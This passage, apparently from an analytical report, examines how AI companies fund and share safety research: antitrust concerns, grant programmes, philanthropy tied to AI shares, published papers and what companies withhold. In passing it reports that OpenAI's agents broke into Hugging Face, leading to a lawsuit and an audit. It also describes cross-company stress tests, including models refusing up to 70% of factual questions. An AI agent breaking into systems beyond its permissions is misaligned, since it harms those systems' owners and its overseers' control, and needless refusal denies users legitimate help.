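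Antitrust enforcers were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under the previous administration, said that real safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that none had yet asked for a meeting, although OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same week that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

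On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they call an illegal agreement to slow development. The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements that the companies' leaders made on the day of Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. The suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act, although it isn't about joint research. No guidance from the DOJ or the FTC would have prevented it.

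Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for sharing technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow the rollout of AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out.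 This objection matters less for joint research than for a slowdown, because companies that pool money for a test they would not have built separately can argue that they have added something to the market, without asking a court to trade competition for safety.

The DOJ issued AI guidance in December, but it covers how companies should control their own use of the technology (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026). New European Commission guidance covers how dominant companies may treat their competitors (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). Neither is about agreements among firms to fund shared research. The EU does have a 2023 regulation on joint research and development, which recognises that such research can speed up new products and lower prices. Felstead suggests that exemptions of this kind could protect safety collaboration,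 but leaves the details to later work.

Most of the 2026 dispute was about slowing down, which carries the highest legal risk. A contract to pay for shared research carries much less, and the companies could have asked the DOJ about one at any time. If they don't fund research together, disagreement over who should pay is at least as likely to be the reason as antitrust law.

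## What leading AI companies have funded and shared

If the leading developers form a privileged group, Olson's theory predicts that the company with the largest stake will pay the most for shared safety research, or all of it in the simplest version. Companies with small stakes should pay little, even relative to their size, and the large company shouldn't need an agreement with them. Total funding should still be less than would be best for the group. Nobody knows how much would be best, but good projects that can't find funding would suggest a shortfall.

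The theory also predicts crowding out, so a company should spend less when a government or a rival pays for the same work.

### Grants to outside researchers

Companies have been paying outsiders for safety research since at least 2023. In October of that year, four members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund. Two months later OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to offer "Superalignment" grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

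The largest pool of money is the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon, public bodies and philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others then raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI is the only company whose contribution that announcement specifies.

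OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant gives it no influence over which projects get money. It reasons that companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that would matter if today's main methods stopped working.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Its partners are Google.org, two philanthropic funders and ARIA, a British government research agency, and the announcement gives a single funding total for all of them. The research suits joint funding because no company can make such interactions safe by testing only its own agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that in most current systems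 one operator still runs all the agents, but agents from different operators are starting to share infrastructure.

The two most recent offers are of computing. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, offered credits for its model-training platform in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, made a much larger pledge to Britain, described in CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that researchers will get computing capacity from British cloud companies, not grant payments.

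| Date | Who pays | Amount | Who runs it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with philanthropists | Over $10 million in all | The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, and later the Frontier Model Forum | Independent research, mainly on testing models |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million in all | OpenAI | Grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academics, non-profits and individuals |
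| July 2025 | Anthropic and Amazon, with others | Part of over £15 million | UK AISI | Alignment research |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) | UK AISI, with help from Renaissance Philanthropy | Projects that the existing process selects, typically £50,000 to £1 million each |
| February 2026 | Microsoft, with others | Part of £12 million in new money, which includes OpenAI's | UK AISI | Same process |
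| June 2026 | Google DeepMind and Google.org, with three others | Part of up to $10 million | The funders jointly | Testbeds, agent networks, infrastructure and oversight |
| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Thinking Machines Lab | Safety research on open-weight models |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | $250 million of computing over five years | British cloud companies supply it | Mainly safety testing of AI agents |

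### How large the sums are

The AI Safety Fund, the Superalignment grants, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call total about $66 million over three years, including money from governments and philanthropists. That is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts at $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, awarded a single grant more than twice as large, $160 million, to Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. Some of Resolution's founders came from the UK AISI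 team that ran the Alignment Project, so they now have far more philanthropic funding than the companies and governments gave them to distribute.

OpenAI's $7.5 million grant easily passes Olson's test. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the grant paid for itself if it cut the chance of a company-ending catastrophe by about 0.0009 percentage points. It is puzzling, then, that OpenAI gave no more. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, a company that was happy to stop when the fund stood at $36 million must have expected another $36 million to be worth only about $25 million to it. That is equivalent to cutting the risk by 0.003 percentage points, far less than the 0.1 points assumed earlier for a $300 million project.

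OpenAI may think that outside research does so little, or that its own researchers would do more with the money. More likely, nobody at OpenAI did a calculation like this, and the company gave what seemed a respectable contribution to a fund of this size.

### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

Much of the philanthropic money that could go to AI safety in the next few years will come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. The projection covers giving to every cause, and Stan notes that it is a model's output, not a commitment.

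Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the December price, the pledged shares are worth about $157 billion. If 1% of that went to outside safety research, it would provide about 24 times as much money as the four programmes above.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic itself also promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline were the December value of $1.63 trillion, the fund would start with about $82 billion. If the company's value then rose 50% and the board added the full 2%, the fund would more than double, to about $171 billion. Anthropic has not committed the fund to safety research, and the only use it describes in any detail is helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

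The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, also held about 26% of the business as of October 2025. It lists "AI Resilience", which includes technical work to reduce AI's risks, as one of its three initial priorities.

Philanthropy that depends on share prices is likely to shrink when people want safety research most. An accident that took 10% off Anthropic's value would cut the combined value of the co-founders' pledge and the new fund by about $24 billion. Donors can avoid some of this loss by selling shares early and holding other assets, but a fund meant to grow with the company has a reason to keep its shares.

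This dependence may also make researchers reluctant to criticise their funders. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety organisations, and that fear of losing money and jobs discourages criticism. The claim about funding seems too strong. The largest technical grant came from Coefficient Giving, which has received most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Fear has not silenced everyone either, as the Center for AI Safety had just organised a public statement against Anthropic that drew more than 1,000 signatories. The concern is more convincing for future funding, because the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is much larger than anything the field has received so far.

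Stan makes a similar point about audits. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is about as large as the whole Alignment Project.

### Research done inside the companies and released

The companies' own published research is probably worth much more than their grants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, has the most useful count of this research. They collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 from OpenAlex, a public database, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide which ones concerned safety and reliability. Of the 1,178 that did, 383 came from the five companies and 795 from six American universities.

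They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a company with two of a paper's four authors got half a paper. On this measure, safety made up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers (roughly 240) and 12% of the universities' (roughly 430). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had many more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

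The table compares the companies' values in March 2025 with their papers on generative AI of all kinds, including safety.

| Company | Approximate value | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $2.8 trillion | 369 | 11,973 |
| Google | $1.9 trillion | 969 | 69,453 |
| Meta | $1.5 trillion | 64 | 12,584 |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | 64 | 17,709 |
| Anthropic | $62 billion | 62 | 8,127 |

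Google published the most papers by a wide margin and also the most safety papers, as expected under the theory for a company with so much to lose. But Anthropic, worth about 2% as much as Microsoft, published about as many papers as OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in citations for safety research. So in 2025 a company with one of the smallest stakes produced some of the most widely used safety research.

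The count is incomplete because the researchers did not search Meta's website and included only an earlier version of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models with human feedback, which leaves out the paper's 13,000 citations. Citations also measure influence rather than spending. But these gaps would have to be very large for Anthropic to be a minor contributor.

Anthropic has kept publishing research. In December 2026, its website's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 35 on interpretability, 39 from the team that stress-tests models and 30 on AI's effects on society. Some are full papers and others are short notes.

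The companies also release tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) is a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 models. The company says building it took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software in which one AI model holds test conversations with another to look for bad behaviour. Petri is the better example of a collective good because it works on any company's models.

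The clearest case of two rivals sharing safety work directly is a joint test that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The project cost little and gave each company a free inspection of its models, but neither could have tested the other's models as thoroughly without permission. It is therefore an example of cooperation within an intermediate group rather than provision by a privileged one.

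### What the companies keep back

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that Google DeepMind might be holding work back for competitive reasons, but also suggest that the company had changed from a pure research laboratory into the home of Google's Gemini product. This finding covers all generative AI research, so it does not show that Google withheld safety work.

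Anthropic and OpenAI published important training methods when they were small, including methods that improved their products. Strauss and colleagues think this research helped make both companies prominent. In 2022 the publicity was probably worth more than the advantage they lost by publishing, but that may no longer be true. This fits the earlier argument that a company has more to lose by publishing as it gains customers.

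Tighter security could also reduce sharing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Protecting model weights from theft is good for safety, but researchers working in these clusters will probably find it harder to publish.

Outside access is also limited. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish what it finds. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that another, Apollo Research, gets information only for agreed tasks and may talk only to certain employees. It also reports that several researchers lost their jobs for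 passing confidential information to METR, another of the four.

None of this indicates how much useful safety research the companies have done but not released. Someone could estimate that by asking the companies' staff, or by checking how often a company's published account of a new model mentions a safety method the company has never described.

### How well the predictions hold

There is little support for the prediction that the company with the largest stake pays the most. OpenAI's $7.5 million is the largest published amount from a single developer in the table, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all worth more than OpenAI, and the announcements of the joint funds don't list how much each company contributed. Among published papers, Google's lead supports the prediction, but Anthropic's record before 2026 contradicts it.

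Small companies pay more for their size than Olson's theory predicts. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) values Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion. Three of its $50,000 grants would be a larger share of that than $7.5 million is of OpenAI's $852 billion. However, the credits cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers onto its platform. The grants also pay for research on making open-weight models safer, and the company releases such models. Olson's condition leaves out private benefits like these.

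Safe Superintelligence, another start-up in Singh's account, says a safe superintelligence is its only product. Investors valued it at $32 billion. A company like that could give away much of its business by publishing its best safety research, so more new companies that aim to build safe AI won't necessarily mean more shared research.

As the theory predicts, the companies have no binding agreement to fund research, but they rarely pay alone. Most of the grant programmes have several funders. The British government set up the largest, found partners and built a process for choosing projects. OpenAI cited this process as one of its reasons for contributing. It had run its own grants in 2023 and could have done so again, but adding to an existing fund was less work. According to the privileged-group argument, governments have less to do when a company has a large enough stake, but here the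 government's work made it easier for companies to give.

There is fairly direct evidence that safety research is underfunded. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. OpenAI said its money would let the fund support more projects that had already passed review, so the fund apparently lacked the money for all the good proposals. Reviewers were presumably judging the benefit to everyone, not just to AI companies, so this shows that funding is less than would be best for society, and only suggests that it is less than would be best for the developers themselves.

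Crowding out is harder to find. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project when it already had over £15 million, and companies kept making grants after philanthropists began making much larger ones. In each case, a company that cared only about total funding would have had less reason to give. But nobody can observe how much OpenAI would have given if the fund had been empty.

Nvidia may be the best fit for Olson's theory, although it is not one of the leading developers. It sells to most of them, so an accident that set back the whole industry would hurt it whichever company was responsible. It also loses little by helping any developer become safer, because safety research doesn't take its customers away. Its pledge of $50 million a year is the largest in the table. But Nvidia is paying with its own product, and the British researchers who use it will get used to working on Nvidia's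 chips.

### Other reasons for paying

Companies could have made all of these payments for reasons other than their stake in avoiding a catastrophe. They might want to build a good reputation, attract researchers, or persuade lawmakers that new rules are unnecessary. Their leaders might also believe that the work is important. The table shows what we would expect to see under each motive.

| Observation | Own stake | Reputation | Recruitment | Fear of regulation | Conviction |
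|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company also gives without announcing it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| It gives less when others fund the same research | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| It pays for outsiders' research as readily as its own | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It gives more when lawmakers threaten new rules, even if the public hasn't noticed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| It keeps giving after its founders leave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

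All the payments in the first table were public, but that is weak evidence that the companies were buying goodwill, because a list made from announcements can't include secret gifts. A gift unrelated to safety is better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to help mathematicians cope with AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*. Neither company faced a catastrophe if mathematicians went without the money, and the two rivals gave on the same day through the same foundation. A few million dollars therefore seems to be what these companies will spend on goodwill in a field that their products disrupt, and OpenAI's alignment grant is only 50% larger than its gift to mathematicians.

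Recruitment explains why companies publish research better than it explains why they give grants, because paying for work at a university does little to help a company hire. But if recruitment were the main reason to publish, the fall in publications in 2024 would be surprising, since the companies were competing hard for researchers then.

Fear of regulation probably explains some of the recent openness. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors around the time of a California lawsuit over its agents' behaviour. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. But OpenAI made its alignment grant in February, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grant can't have been a response to that scandal.

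*Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company was calling for tougher rules, so its political spending doesn't look like an attempt to avoid them. The $40 million is more than the funding for the entire Alignment Project, to which Anthropic is one of many contributors. That is consistent with sincere concern about safety, since a company that thinks all developers need to be more careful might reasonably spend on laws before research. The Center for AI Safety's statement instead accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Rules that an established company can afford more easily than its rivals would serve both safety and Anthropic's own interests.

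Anthropic has also given up training time, which is worth more than its grant money. Mathur reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue over six weeks is about $3.8 billion, so if the delay cost it only 1% of that, it gave up as much as the whole Alignment Project has received. Weeks earlier, thezvi had read the company's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will pay for safety, but most of the work protects its own models and secrets, and the company would have reason to do it from self-interest alone.

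Anthropic said in the announcement of its new fund that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. Its published papers are therefore weak evidence that it is paying for a collective good, unless it also releases work that would have earned it more if kept secret.

The history of OpenAI's Superalignment programme may be the best evidence for separating stake from conviction. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and in July 2023 OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power. During 2024, investors raised their valuation of OpenAI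 from about $86 billion to $157 billion. The company's stake in avoiding a catastrophe therefore nearly doubled in the year it closed its most ambitious programme for preventing one, which suggests that the programme depended more on the two men who ran it than on the stake. However, OpenAI kept other safety teams, which may have continued some of the work.
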